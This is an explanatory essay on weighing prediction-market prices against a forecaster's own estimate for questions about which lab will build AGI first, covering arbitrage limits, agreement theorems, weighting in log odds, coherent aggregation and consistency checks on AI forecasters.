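The 2024 US presidential election was the largest market, with $3.3 billion traded on Polymarket and over $1 billion on Kalshi. Before election night, the two platforms' prices for Donald Trump differed by about 3 cents on average, after trading costs, and by up to 7 cents for sustained periods. Polymarket's contract depended on news organisations calling the result, while Kalshi's depended on the inauguration more than two months later. Few traders can have thought this difference was worth 7 cents, so most of the gap probably came from the difficulty of trading on both sites and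 the wait to be paid.

Gebele and Matthes also simulated a trader who always chose the gap with the highest annual return and held the position until it settled. The strategy earned 1,219% in 800 days over 15 trades. Such returns depend on quick settlement. A position that costs 97 cents and is certain to pay a dollar earns almost 400% a year if it pays in a week, but only 1% a year if it pays in three years.

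### Why arbitrage is weak on AGI questions

AGI contracts are at the slow end of that range, and very little money is available to trade against. Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI before 2030 had about $1,400 of open interest in April 2026. Even if an arbitrageur made 5 cents on each of 1,400 contracts, they would earn only $70 before fees, and they would have to read two sets of rules and wait until 2030.

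Trading costs can also exceed the profit available from contradictory prices. On 28 March 2026, Kalshi's displayed prices for the April and July 2028 deadlines were in the wrong order. A trader could in principle have bought Yes on July for 48 cents and No on April for 49, paying 97 cents for a guaranteed payout of at least a dollar. But if both contracts had the same 8-cent spread as the 2030 contract, with the displayed prices in the middle, each purchase would have cost 4 cents more. Fees at Kalshi's older rate would have added about 3.5 cents in total, so the trader would have paid about $1.08 for the same guarantee. A trader could instead post offers and wait for someone to accept them, but might end up with only one of the two contracts.

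Differences in the rules can turn a supposedly safe pair of contracts into a loss. Say a trader pays a total of 97 cents for Yes on Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI and No on Polymarket's. If an executive then makes a remark like Greg Brockman's in September 2026, and this time Polymarket accepts it as an announcement but Kalshi does not, both contracts lose. A 3% chance of this wipes out the expected profit, unless the opposite mismatch is also possible.

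The safer pair is Yes on the contract with looser rules and No on the stricter one. If the looser contract pays whenever the stricter one does, at least one of the two bets must win, so traders can safely correct a price gap only when the looser contract is cheaper. If it costs more, the gap may simply reflect its looser rules. Few people can trade on both sites anyway, because Kalshi mainly serves Americans and Polymarket operates under different legal restrictions.

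None of this applies to the two first-lab questions, because traders cannot arbitrage between them. Nobody can buy or sell a Metaculus forecast or offset mana against dollars. In November 2025, Manifold had Google at 24% and Metaculus had Alphabet at 35%. A Manifold user who trusted Metaculus could have bought Google, but that would have been a risky bet that Metaculus was right, on a question with different rules.

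### How large a gap to expect

Even if everyone agreed about the chance of an event, prices on different platforms could differ by as much as it costs to trade the gap away. For two contracts on the same event, that limit is roughly

half of each spread + fees + the cost of waiting.

For a contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030, with about three years to run and a price near 50 cents, trading costs come to about 5.2 cents: 2.5 cents for half of Kalshi's 5-cent spread, 1 cent for half of an assumed 2-cent spread on Polymarket, and about 1.7 cents for Kalshi's fee. If traders require a return of 4.36% a year, the middle estimate from Gebele and Matthes' study of the settlement discount, and Kalshi pays 3.50% interest, waiting costs about 2 cents when Polymarket includes the contract in its 4% scheme and about 7 cents when it doesn't. Adding the trading costs gives a limit of about 7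 cents in the first case and 12 in the second.

The typical gap should be smaller than the limit because both groups of traders read the same news. Gebele and Matthes found gaps of 2% to 4% beyond trading costs, mostly in markets that were busier and shorter-running than those on AGI, so it is reasonable to expect a gap of around five points for AGI contracts. The table gives the limit for other prices that should agree, using the same required return.

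| Prices that should agree | What corrects them | Largest gap without any disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Answers within one Manifold multiple-choice market | The site's formula | Rounding |
| Yes prices in one Polymarket question, when they total more than $1 | Conversion of No contracts | Spreads and fees |
| The same prices, when they total less than $1 | Buying every Yes and waiting three years | 12 cents without interest, plus spreads and fees |
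| Two Kalshi deadlines in the wrong order, as in March 2026 | Buying both contracts and waiting two years | About 13 points |
| OpenAI's announcement on Kalshi and Polymarket | Buying one contract on each site | 7 to 12 points |
| First-lab odds on Manifold and Metaculus | Nothing | No limit |

Kalshi's scheme for returning collateral may reduce the cost of waiting shown in the fourth row, but that cost accounts for less than 2 of the 13 points. The rest comes from spreads and fees, which would shrink if more people traded.

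## Deciding whether to disregard a linked market

Spreads, fees and the wait for payout can explain a gap of up to about twelve points between two contracts on the same AGI event, but not the 25-point gap between a forecaster's estimate of 20% and a market price of 45 cents. Either the forecaster is wrong, the traders are wrong, or the contract is about a different event. Before ignoring the price, the forecaster should consider whether the traders know more.

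### The case for deferring to a price

Two people who start with the same beliefs can end up with different probabilities if they see different evidence. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that their probabilities must be equal once those probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. In his example, two people who know nothing about a coin's bias each toss it once in private. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, the first puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds and the second puts it at one third. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half.

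Econlib quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who call someone else's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". A market price summarises many people's opinions, so a forecaster has a reason to move an estimate towards it even without hearing their arguments.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982) applied the same idea to betting in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. In their example, traders A and B consider an even-money bet in a world with five possible states.

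| State | Probability | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

A can't tell state 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. B can't tell state 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. In state 3, each calculates a two-thirds chance of winning, so the bet looks good to both. But B would refuse to bet in state 1, where A usually wins. If A knows the state is 1 or 2 and B accepts, the state must be 2, where A usually loses. A should therefore refuse in both. By the same reasoning, B should refuse in states 4 and 5. Both would then bet only in state 3, where each has an even chance and neither expects to gain.

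Milgrom and Stokey proved that rational, risk-averse traders who agree on how to interpret evidence won't trade just because they have different information. Someone who thinks a 45-cent contract is worth 20 cents should therefore ask why others are willing to pay 45 cents for it.

People trade, so the no-trade theorem's assumptions can't all hold in practice. *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (Uneasy Money, 2021) quotes Milgrom and Stokey asking how information gets into prices if the people who have it don't trade on it. Aumann's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a forecaster reading a price either, because the traders don't know the forecaster's estimate.

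A forecaster also can't tell from a probability how much evidence supports it. In another version of the coin example, each person may have made several tosses. Three heads in four tosses give the same two-thirds estimate as one head in one toss, so someone who has made four tosses may reasonably trust their own evidence more. A price of 45 cents could likewise come from months of research or from a few guesses. Aumann accepted that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors. A forecaster needs evidence of such an error, or a reason to think the price contains little relevant information, to ignore a price.

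### How often forecasters beat prices

IARPA, which funded DAGGRE, also sponsored a forecasting tournament on world politics between 2011 and 2015. During two of its seasons, Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a poll (*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, 2017). The market was more accurate than the simple average of the poll. But polls of teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the results. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, the stage most AGI questions have reached. The team polls beat the market even though the comparison excluded the very best forecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

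Prices can miss information that traders have. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, asked traders to state a probability before every trade. The combined probabilities were at least as accurate as the prices, and using both was significantly more accurate than using prices alone. In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), markets and team polls did not differ significantly in accuracy, but in both, small groups of elite forecasters beat crowds three times their size. These results give a lone forecaster less reason to disregard a market, since such a forecaster has no team and perhaps no record.

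Critics and defenders of prediction markets can both cite the 2024 US election. Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* (2025) examines more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the campaign. On PredictIt, 93% of markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Prices for identical contracts also differed between exchanges. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that the least accurate markets were on niche events, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word. Prices for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump did not add up to a dollar on 62 of the 65 days before the election.

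Crane and Strumpf (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, using data that Kalshi supplied. Kalshi's prices beat every poll-based model in the presidential race, the seven battleground states and 19 Senate races. In the national race, the four markets without tight betting limits had Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185, against 0.241 to 0.252 for three poll-based models (lower is better). But all those daily scores depend on a single result. A forecaster who gave Trump 59% every day would have scored 0.168, compared with 0.25 for one who gave him 50%.

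One result is weak evidence about which of two similar probabilities was right. Before the election, the writer of Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* was 90% confident that Metaculus was right to give Trump about 50% and that Polymarket was wrong to give him about 60%. After Trump won, Bayes' rule reduced that confidence only to

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 88%.

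The 2022 midterms had gone the other way. FiveThirtyEight's model beat Manifold, Polymarket and PredictIt, according to Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*.

AI forecasters allow tests on many more questions. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) compared market prices with forecasts from an AI system they had developed at the investment firm Bridgewater. The table gives the Brier scores.

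| Questions | Market price | AI system | Mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from an existing benchmark | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| 1,610 from busier markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 |
| 64 from live markets in August 2025 | 0.111 | 0.100 | – |

On the 1,610 questions, the AI system was less accurate than the price, but a mixture of the two that gave the AI a third of the weight was more accurate than either. On the 76 benchmark questions, adding the price did not improve the AI forecast. The live test was too small to separate the two. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also found that mixing AI forecasts with prices improved accuracy, in markets on which words companies would use in earnings calls. The gains are usually small. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that a forecast could improve on the price of a busy market by about 0.01 to 0.03 Brier points.

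A forecaster should rely mostly on the market price when the market is actively traded and covers exactly the event being forecast. AGI markets run for years, have few traders and often resolve on a different event, so a forecaster has more reason to disagree with their prices.

### Grounds for giving a market little weight

**The market settles on a different event.** A forecaster can test for this by describing a plausible case in which the market pays out but the event they care about doesn't happen, or the reverse, and estimating how likely that case is. Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. He later appeared in outfits that some media outlets called suits, and a menswear expert agreed that one met the technical definition. After several reversals, the voters who settle Polymarket's disputes chose No, as Astral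 Codex Ten recounts. Someone using that market to predict whether Zelensky would dress formally could have been misled even if every trader had correctly predicted the ruling.

**The market has a known distortion.** The forecaster should be able to state the direction and size of the error from evidence about other markets. For example, if a market pays no interest, the wait for payment can raise the price of a 5% chance to about 16 cents, and a forecaster can reverse that calculation. A price that can be corrected is still useful, so a known distortion justifies ignoring a market only when the correction is too uncertain to leave much information.

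Complaints about who is trading usually don't justify disregarding a market. In 2024, critics said that markets overrated Trump because their traders did not resemble voters. Crane and Strumpf confirm that 86% of Kalshi's election traders were male and half were under 30. But people who traded only once put 73% of their money on Harris, and those who made more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the volume, bet in directions unrelated to the politics of their home areas. The similar complaint that Manifold's users are AI enthusiasts may have more force, because informed traders there have less money to correct everyone else. On PredictIt in 2016, where no trader could put more than $850 into a contract, registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats.

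One reason to disregard a linked market is that it is thin or stale. A forecaster can check how much money it would take to move the price by five points, and whether anyone has traded since the last important news. Kalshi's 24 contracts on individual House races opened six days before the 2024 election and attracted less than $250,000 in total. They were an exception to Kalshi's success and were less accurate than FiveThirtyEight's model, with a Brier score of 0.241 against 0.192.

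Low trading alone justifies giving a market less weight, but not assuming that its price is wrong. Good Authority reports that in 2024, markets with more trading were no more accurate than others on similar types of event. In an experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues found that markets using Hanson's formula to fill bets automatically were more accurate than ordinary exchanges, especially on questions with little activity. A small Manifold market, which can also fill bets automatically, may therefore deserve more trust than an equally small Kalshi market.

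**The market copies a source the forecaster has already counted.** To test this, a forecaster can check whether the price ever moves before the other source or without it. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) used methods from stock-market research to see where new information entered prices on nine betting platforms during the 2024 election. They attributed nearly 85% of it to Polymarket and Betfair, so someone who weighted all nine prices equally would have counted much of the same information several times. AGI contracts trade too rarely for this analysis, but a forecaster can instead consider what information the traders probably used. For example, Kalshi's market on the best AI partly reflects the strong models that already raised Anthropic's probability in the provisional estimate.

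**The forecaster knows something specific that the price doesn't reflect.** They should be able to name the fact, explain why traders haven't used it and say which way it should move the price. Public news rarely qualifies in a busy market. When Elon Musk announced on 27 June 2025 that Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, the odds of a release that year jumped to at least 95%, according to Alur and colleagues. News is more likely to leave an AGI contract's price unchanged, but the forecaster should check whether it did. Following AI closely doesn't count as specific information, because many traders do that too.

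### Why disagreement is not enough

If a forecaster disregards markets because they disagree with the forecaster's own estimate, the remaining markets will always agree with it. Suppose the estimate is 22% and five markets stand at 20%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 50%. Dropping every market more than ten points away from 22% lowers the average from 35% to 22.5%, and the estimate appears to have strong support.

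Forecasters can guard against this by asking whether they would have raised the same objection if the price had agreed with their own estimate. A forecaster who rejects a market at 45% because only 60 people have traded should be equally sceptical of a 60-person market at 22%. In 2024, much of the criticism of prediction markets appeared after their odds for Trump had risen 5 to 10 points above those of the leading models. If the odds had matched, the traders' age and sex would probably have attracted much less attention. Writing down objections and choosing a weight for the market before looking at its price also helps.

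The case for disregarding a market is also stronger if the forecaster predicted the direction of its error before seeing the price. Manifold's first-lab market meets this condition, because anyone can work out from its rules alone which companies the 2030 fallback should favour.

Explanations for a gap between markets are less reliable when they are made after the gap appears. In 2024 the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that manipulation was probably behind Trump's high odds on Polymarket. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the identity and motive of the trader responsible became known. Even a forecaster who correctly predicts the direction of a market's error still has to estimate its size.

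### "If it is mispriced, why not bet?"

Whether a long wait for payment justifies passing up a trade depends on how far the price is from the forecaster's own estimate. At Octagon AI's quotes from early 2026, No on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 cost 57 cents, or about 58.7 cents with Kalshi's older fee. Someone who puts the chance of an announcement at 20% values No at 80 cents. If the same quotes were available with three years left, the expected return would be about 11% a year, plus any interest from Kalshi, which makes the wait a poor reason to decline the trade.

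Someone who puts the chance at 40% values No at 60 cents, so the expected return is less than 1% a year before interest. They can reasonably think the price is a few points too high and still not trade.

There are other good reasons not to bet. The exchange may offer only a few contracts at the quoted price, and an expected profit of $36 on a $100 stake may not be worth the time it takes to read the rules. The forecaster may live somewhere the exchange can't serve, or worry that a vague announcement will lead the exchange to settle the contract the wrong way. Selling early avoids the wait for settlement, but the profit then depends on other traders changing their minds.

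Even where nobody can bet real money, as on the two first-lab questions, a forecaster can imagine that the contract will settle next month and pay immediately. If they still wouldn't bet at the current price, for reasons other than the rules or the stake, they probably don't believe their own estimate and should move it towards the market.

### How much weight to take away

Disregarding a market means giving it a weight of zero, and a small weight is usually better. Forecasters often combine probabilities using log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, moving from 1% to 2% is a much bigger change than moving from 50% to 51%. With a weight of w on the price,

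log odds of forecast = (1 − w) × log odds of own estimate + w × log odds of price.

An estimate of 20% has log odds of −1.39, and a price of 45% has log odds of −0.20. With a weight of 0.2 on the price, the weighted average is 0.8 × (−1.39) + 0.2 × (−0.20) = −1.15, or a probability of about 24%.

The table also shows how much each forecast is expected to increase the Brier score, compared with forecasting the true probability. This increase is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability.

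| Weight on the price | Forecast | Cost if 20% is right | Cost if 45% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0.063 |
| 0.2 | 24% | 0.002 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.063 | 0 |

Giving the market price a weight of 0.2, rather than ignoring it, worsens the forecaster's score very little if their own probability is right and improves it by about 0.019 if the market's is. If one of the two probabilities must be right, ignoring the price is better only if the forecaster is more than about 92% sure of their own. Finding a flaw in a market rarely justifies that much confidence.

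For a thin, long-running market on exactly the right event, a weight of about 0.5 seems reasonable. A serious but partial objection might reduce it to 0.2. These figures are judgements, because too few AGI questions have settled to measure them. If a forecaster gives a weight of 0.25 to each of two exchanges at 45%, the forecast is 31%. But if one exchange just follows the other, the two should share a single weight of 0.25, which makes the forecast 25%.

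Zero weight is appropriate when a linked market's price contains no new information about the event. To check, the forecaster can imagine the price jumping to 90% without any visible news. If they would want to know why, the market deserves some attention, even if its current price isn't a usable estimate.

### A wrong price or a different event

A contract trading at 45 cents is mispriced if the best available probability of the event it covers is 30%. A contract on OpenAI announcing AGI covers only the announcement, so it can be correctly priced even if OpenAI is less likely than the price implies to build AGI first. Someone who buys No because OpenAI's system "isn't really AGI" will lose if OpenAI officially says that it is.

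The distinction affects every calculation that uses the price. In spring 2026, Kalshi's prices implied a 44% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2030 and a 57% chance that any company would, and therefore a 77% chance that OpenAI would if any company did. If a forecaster thinks traders have overestimated OpenAI's willingness to make an announcement and lowers the 44% to 35%, the conditional probability falls to 61%, assuming the 57% doesn't change. But if the forecaster's only objection is that the announcement might be false, both the 44% and the 77% should stay as they are. The forecaster should instead correct the probability that OpenAI is the first to build AGI, given that it announces AGI.

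### Verdicts on three markets

The decisive objection to using Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 is that it settles on an announcement, not on who builds AGI first. Its 44% price is only slightly distorted, because it is near the middle of the range. However, the price was copied in April 2026, before the Astra launch, and Polymarket's contract on OpenAI probably reflects much of the same information.

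The price may not even conflict with the provisional estimate. Suppose OpenAI would announce AGI before 2030 in 60% of the futures in which it is first and in 35% of the others. Both figures are invented. With a 35% chance of being first, OpenAI's chance of making an announcement would be

0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 35% ≈ 44%,

the same as the market price. If the price rose to 54%, the same figures would raise OpenAI's chance of being first by only about two points, and by nothing if executives had simply become bolder. The forecaster should give the 44% no weight as an estimate of who will be first, and treat large changes in the price as weak evidence.

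The table's latest odds for Manifold's first-to-reveal market are from November 2025, when 60 people had traded. These prices can't reflect anything that happened in 2026, including the release of the models that put Anthropic ahead on Epoch AI's index. That alone justifies giving them no weight.

A current copy would still have the problem of the fallback. If a is the chance that AGI arrives in time and g is a company's chance of having made the most progress if it doesn't, the company's chance of being first if AGI does arrive in time is

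(price − (1 − a)g) / a.

Suppose a is 40% and the price of OpenAI/Microsoft is still 29%. The implied chance that OpenAI/Microsoft will be first is 35% if g is 25%, but only 20% if g is 35%. A ten-point uncertainty about who will look furthest ahead therefore becomes a fifteen-point uncertainty about who will be first. After making this adjustment, a forecaster might give a fresh price a weight of 0.1 to 0.2.

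Alphabet's shares trade heavily and their price is up to date, but ordinary business news can move it as much as a one-percentage-point change in Alphabet's chance of reaching AGI first would. The forecaster also can't predict the direction of the error, since AGI could raise or lower the company's value.

The level of the share price therefore deserves no weight. A sharp move just after news about one laboratory might justify changing the forecast by one percentage point, if rivals' shares didn't move in the same way. Anthropic's shares could be more informative after it goes public. If being first were worth $5 trillion, an extra percentage point of probability would be worth about 3% of a company valued at $1.6 trillion.

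### Scoring forecasts with and without the market

A forecaster can learn whether their objections to a market are sound by recording two forecasts for each question, one made without the market and one that includes it. The first-lab question will settle only once, so the record has to come from questions that settle sooner. Examples include which company's model will top a ranking next month, whether a laboratory will release a model by a certain date, and whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027. Each entry should contain the date, the forecaster's own estimate, any objections to the market, the market price, the weight given to that price and the combined forecast. The forecaster should record the estimate and objections before looking at the price.

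Suppose the forecast is 20% without the market and 31% with it. Using the market improves the Brier score from 0.64 to 0.48 if the event happens, and worsens it from 0.04 to 0.10 if it doesn't. The average change in score over many questions shows whether the weights are helping.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used a suitable method to compare AI models. They subtracted one model's score from another's on each question both had answered, and averaged the differences. They then resampled these questions 10,000 times to see how much the average varied. If the middle 95% of those averages includes zero, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either model. Using the same questions for both models matters because scores differed more between topics, such as sports and weather, than between the Claude models they tested.

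Small improvements take a long time to detect. With about 1,500 questions, Li and colleagues could detect a difference of 0.009 between two versions of Claude Opus. A forecaster will have far fewer questions. If we assume that the difference between the two forecasts' scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, 20 independent questions give a margin of error of about 0.04. That is larger than the whole improvement *Foresight Arena* describes as possible in a busy market. With 100 questions, the margin falls to 0.02. Monthly questions about the same ranking overlap, so twelve of them provide less evidence than twelve unrelated ones.

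Questions that settle quickly may also make prices look more useful than they are for AGI. Atanasov and colleagues note that ordinary exchanges did worse than team polls when settlement was months away, but about as well in the last few weeks. The record should therefore include some questions that run for a year or more, with forecasts from near the start, even though scoring them will take longer.

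## Combining the remaining forecasts into one consistent set

After a forecaster has weighted each source, the sources will still disagree, and their probabilities may be inconsistent with one another. The forecaster then needs to find one coherent set of probabilities that is as close as possible to the sources, and closest to those with the most weight.

### Why consistency pays

Suppose a forecaster gives OpenAI a 60% chance of being first and a 50% chance of not being first, and will bet at those odds. Someone can sell the forecaster a Yes contract for 60 cents and a No contract for 50. Exactly one of the contracts pays a dollar, so the forecaster loses 10 cents whatever happens. If the two forecasts added up to only 90%, the other person could buy both contracts from the forecaster for 90 cents and make the same profit. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that only forecasts that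 obey the rules of probability are safe from a certain loss of this kind.

Many forecasters never bet, and nobody has to accept every offer. De Finetti had a second argument, which relies on accuracy instead of money. Let the forecasts be a for the event and b against it, and let d = a + b − 1 be the excess over 100%. The repair is to subtract d/2 from each. If the event happens, the total squared error changes from (1 − a)² + b² to

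(1 − a + d/2)² + (b − d/2)² = (1 − a)² + b² − d²/2.

If the event doesn't happen, a and b swap places and the score improves by the same amount. The repaired forecasts therefore score better in both cases unless d was zero. Here d is 0.1, so the score improves by 0.005.

| Outcome | Squared error of 60% and 50% | Squared error of 55% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.610 | 0.605 |

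Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended this to any finite list of linked events. Their theorem covers every continuous scoring rule that is "proper", meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. For every incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens, and this is not true of any coherent set. In one of their examples, someone gives 95% to an event and 55% to a broader event that includes it. Forecasts of 60% and 90% score better in all three possible outcomes.

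The proof is easiest to picture with squared error. Each possible outcome is a point with one coordinate per event, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Coherent forecasts are weighted averages of these points, and together they form a solid shape with the points as its corners. If a forecast lies outside the shape, moving it to the nearest point in the shape brings it closer to every corner, including the outcome that turns out to be true. Other scoring rules need a different measure of distance, but the argument is the same.

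In the theorem, the total score is the sum of the scores for each event. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the argument for coherence still holds under much weaker conditions.

The guarantee covers only the total score, so making the forecasts consistent may not help someone who cares about only one of the linked questions. When the forecaster in the table lowers 60% to 55% and the event happens, the error on that forecast rises from 0.16 to about 0.20. The total still improves because the error on the forecast against the event falls from 0.25 to about 0.20.

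### From separate sources to one distribution

A forecaster can carry out the repair on a whole set of AGI questions in four steps:

1. List outcomes that are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Four candidates (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and another organisation) and two arrival periods (before 2030, and 2030 to 2040) give eight outcomes, and "no AGI before 2041" makes nine.
2. Write each source's forecast as a sum over those outcomes.
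3. Give each source a weight.
4. Find the nine probabilities that add up to 100% and have the smallest weighted distance from the sources.

The second step is where the rules of each question matter.

| Question | What it adds up |
|---|---|
| Will AGI arrive before 2030? | The four outcomes before 2030 |
| Will OpenAI be first, if anyone is? | The two OpenAI outcomes, divided by all eight outcomes with AGI |
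| Will a for-profit corporation be first? | The outcomes for the three leaders, plus the for-profit part of "another organisation" |
| Will OpenAI announce AGI before 2030? | All nine outcomes, each multiplied by the chance of an announcement in that case |

For the fourth step, the forecaster has to choose a measure of distance. One choice is the squared difference between each forecast and its replacement. Another is relative entropy, which depends more on proportional changes. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, discuss a version that treats every forecast as a yes-or-no question. If f is the original forecast and p its replacement, the distance is

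p ln(p / f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − f)).

The table applies three measures to invented forecasts for four laboratories, which total 110%.

| Laboratory | Forecast | Squared distance | Relative entropy of the whole list | Relative entropy, yes-or-no version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 37.5% | 36.4% | 36.8% |
| B | 35% | 32.5% | 31.8% | 32.0% |
| C | 20% | 17.5% | 18.2% | 17.9% |
| D | 15% | 12.5% | 13.6% | 13.3% |

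Minimising squared distance subtracts 2.5 points from every probability, and minimising relative entropy over the whole list divides every probability by 1.1. These are the "subtract equally" and "divide by the total" methods for market prices, so each method gives the nearest coherent forecast by its own measure. Minimising the yes-or-no version of relative entropy divides every laboratory's odds by about 1.15.

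The choice between squared distance and relative entropy barely matters for these four laboratories. It matters more for organisations with a small chance of being first, because squared distance can reduce that chance to zero. Relative entropy never does, so it is better for a list that includes universities and start-ups.

When several sources forecast the same event, finding the probability nearest to their forecasts is the same as pooling them. Squared distance gives the weighted average of the forecasts, while the yes-or-no version gives the weighted average of their log odds. The two results can differ a lot if one forecast is close to zero. For forecasts of 1% and 40% with equal weights, the ordinary average is 20.5% and the log-odds average is 7.6%. Because one very confident forecast can nearly override the others in the log-odds average, that method is safe only if there is good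 reason to trust that forecast.

Neither method makes the combined forecast more confident when the sources have independent evidence. If both people in Aumann's coin example had seen heads, any average of their forecasts would be two thirds, but someone who knew about both tosses would say three quarters. Forecasters of AGI mostly read the same news, so there is little reason to push their average further from 50%.

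### Doing this with thousands of forecasts

*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* points out that simple averaging works only if every expert is coherent and answers every question. Forecasting platforms meet neither condition, because their odds can contradict one another and their questions differ. For example, Kalshi's AGI contracts are about announcements, while Metaculus also has a question about which lab will be first.

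Psychologists first tried the repair on individuals. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students to estimate the chances of simple and complex weather events, then searched for the coherent distribution nearest to each student's answers. No student's answers were coherent, but the nearest coherent forecasts were close to them. In *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, Osherson and Vardi applied the idea to panels of experts who judge different but overlapping events.

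Finding the nearest coherent set can take far too long when there are many events, for the same reason that a large combinatorial market is hard to price. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues developed a method that ran orders of magnitude faster than existing tools on several real data sets.

The largest test used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) adjusted the estimates to make them coherent, giving more weight to people who seemed more credible. The weighted method was significantly more accurate than unweighted versions of the same adjustment and took about as long. The weighted and unweighted versions both produced coherent forecasts, so the comparison measures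 the benefit of the weights.

The coherence of each person's forecasts can help set how much weight they get. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* builds on earlier work that gave less weight to people whose answers to related questions contradicted one another. A forecaster could do the same with users who forecast both the date of AGI and the wait until superintelligence, but platforms usually publish only the combined forecasts.

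### Checking AI forecasters for contradictions

An AI forecaster can answer any number of linked questions, so it can supply forecasts that the platforms lack. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used ten rules to test whether such answers are consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must total 100%, and a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it.

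To measure a contradiction, they treated the AI's forecasts as prices in a market that uses Hanson's pricing formula, with b set at $1. The score is the largest profit a trader could guarantee. Forecasts of 50% and 60% on an event and its opposite would give a profit of about one cent, and they counted any profit of one cent or more as a failure. The 60% and 50% in the earlier example would only just fail.

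OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, often gave inconsistent forecasts on questions from Metaculus and Manifold. It contradicted itself in 58% of tests that asked about an event and its opposite, 56% of tests that asked the same question in different words, and 27% of tests where one event implied another.

The AI forecasters in the study that contradicted themselves more also tended to be less accurate, at least for some rules. Violations of the rule about conditional probabilities correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from the two platforms and at 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set but −0.36 on the second. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and part of the correlation probably reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent.

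Repairing the contradictions did not reliably improve accuracy in a test with GPT-4o mini. A program asked the model related questions, found the nearest consistent set of answers, and returned the revised answer to the original question. The revised answers were more consistent under the rules used for the repair, but not reliably under other rules. The lack of a reliable gain in accuracy fits the theorem, which guarantees a better total score across all the linked questions but not a better score on the original one. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question would also pass several of the consistency tests.

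AI forecasters have improved a great deal since then, so o1-mini's failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, in September 2026, and that others came second and fifth. Conditional questions may remain a weak point. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AIs significantly worse at them about a year before November 2026, and that experts still thought they trailed the best human forecasters.

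For now, a forecaster who uses an AI should ask each linked question in a separate conversation, so that the model can't adjust its answers to match. If the answers then contradict one another badly, the AI's forecast deserves less weight.

### Pooling Metaculus and Manifold

The two first-lab questions have copies from the same month, November 2025, which makes them a good test of how much the method matters. With a weight of w on Metaculus, each candidate's pooled probability is proportional to

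(Metaculus probability)^w × (Manifold probability)^(1 − w),

and the forecaster then rescales the results to 100%. This also removes the small excess in the prices on *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, which add up to 100.7%.

| Forecast, in % | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 35.2 | 21.5 | 17.7 | 25.6 |
| Manifold | 24 | 29 | 12 | 35.7 |
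| Pooled, equal weights | 29.4 | 25.3 | 14.7 | 30.6 |
| Pooled, three quarters on Metaculus | 32.3 | 23.4 | 16.2 | 28.1 |
| Pooled, three quarters on Manifold | 26.6 | 27.1 | 13.3 | 33.1 |
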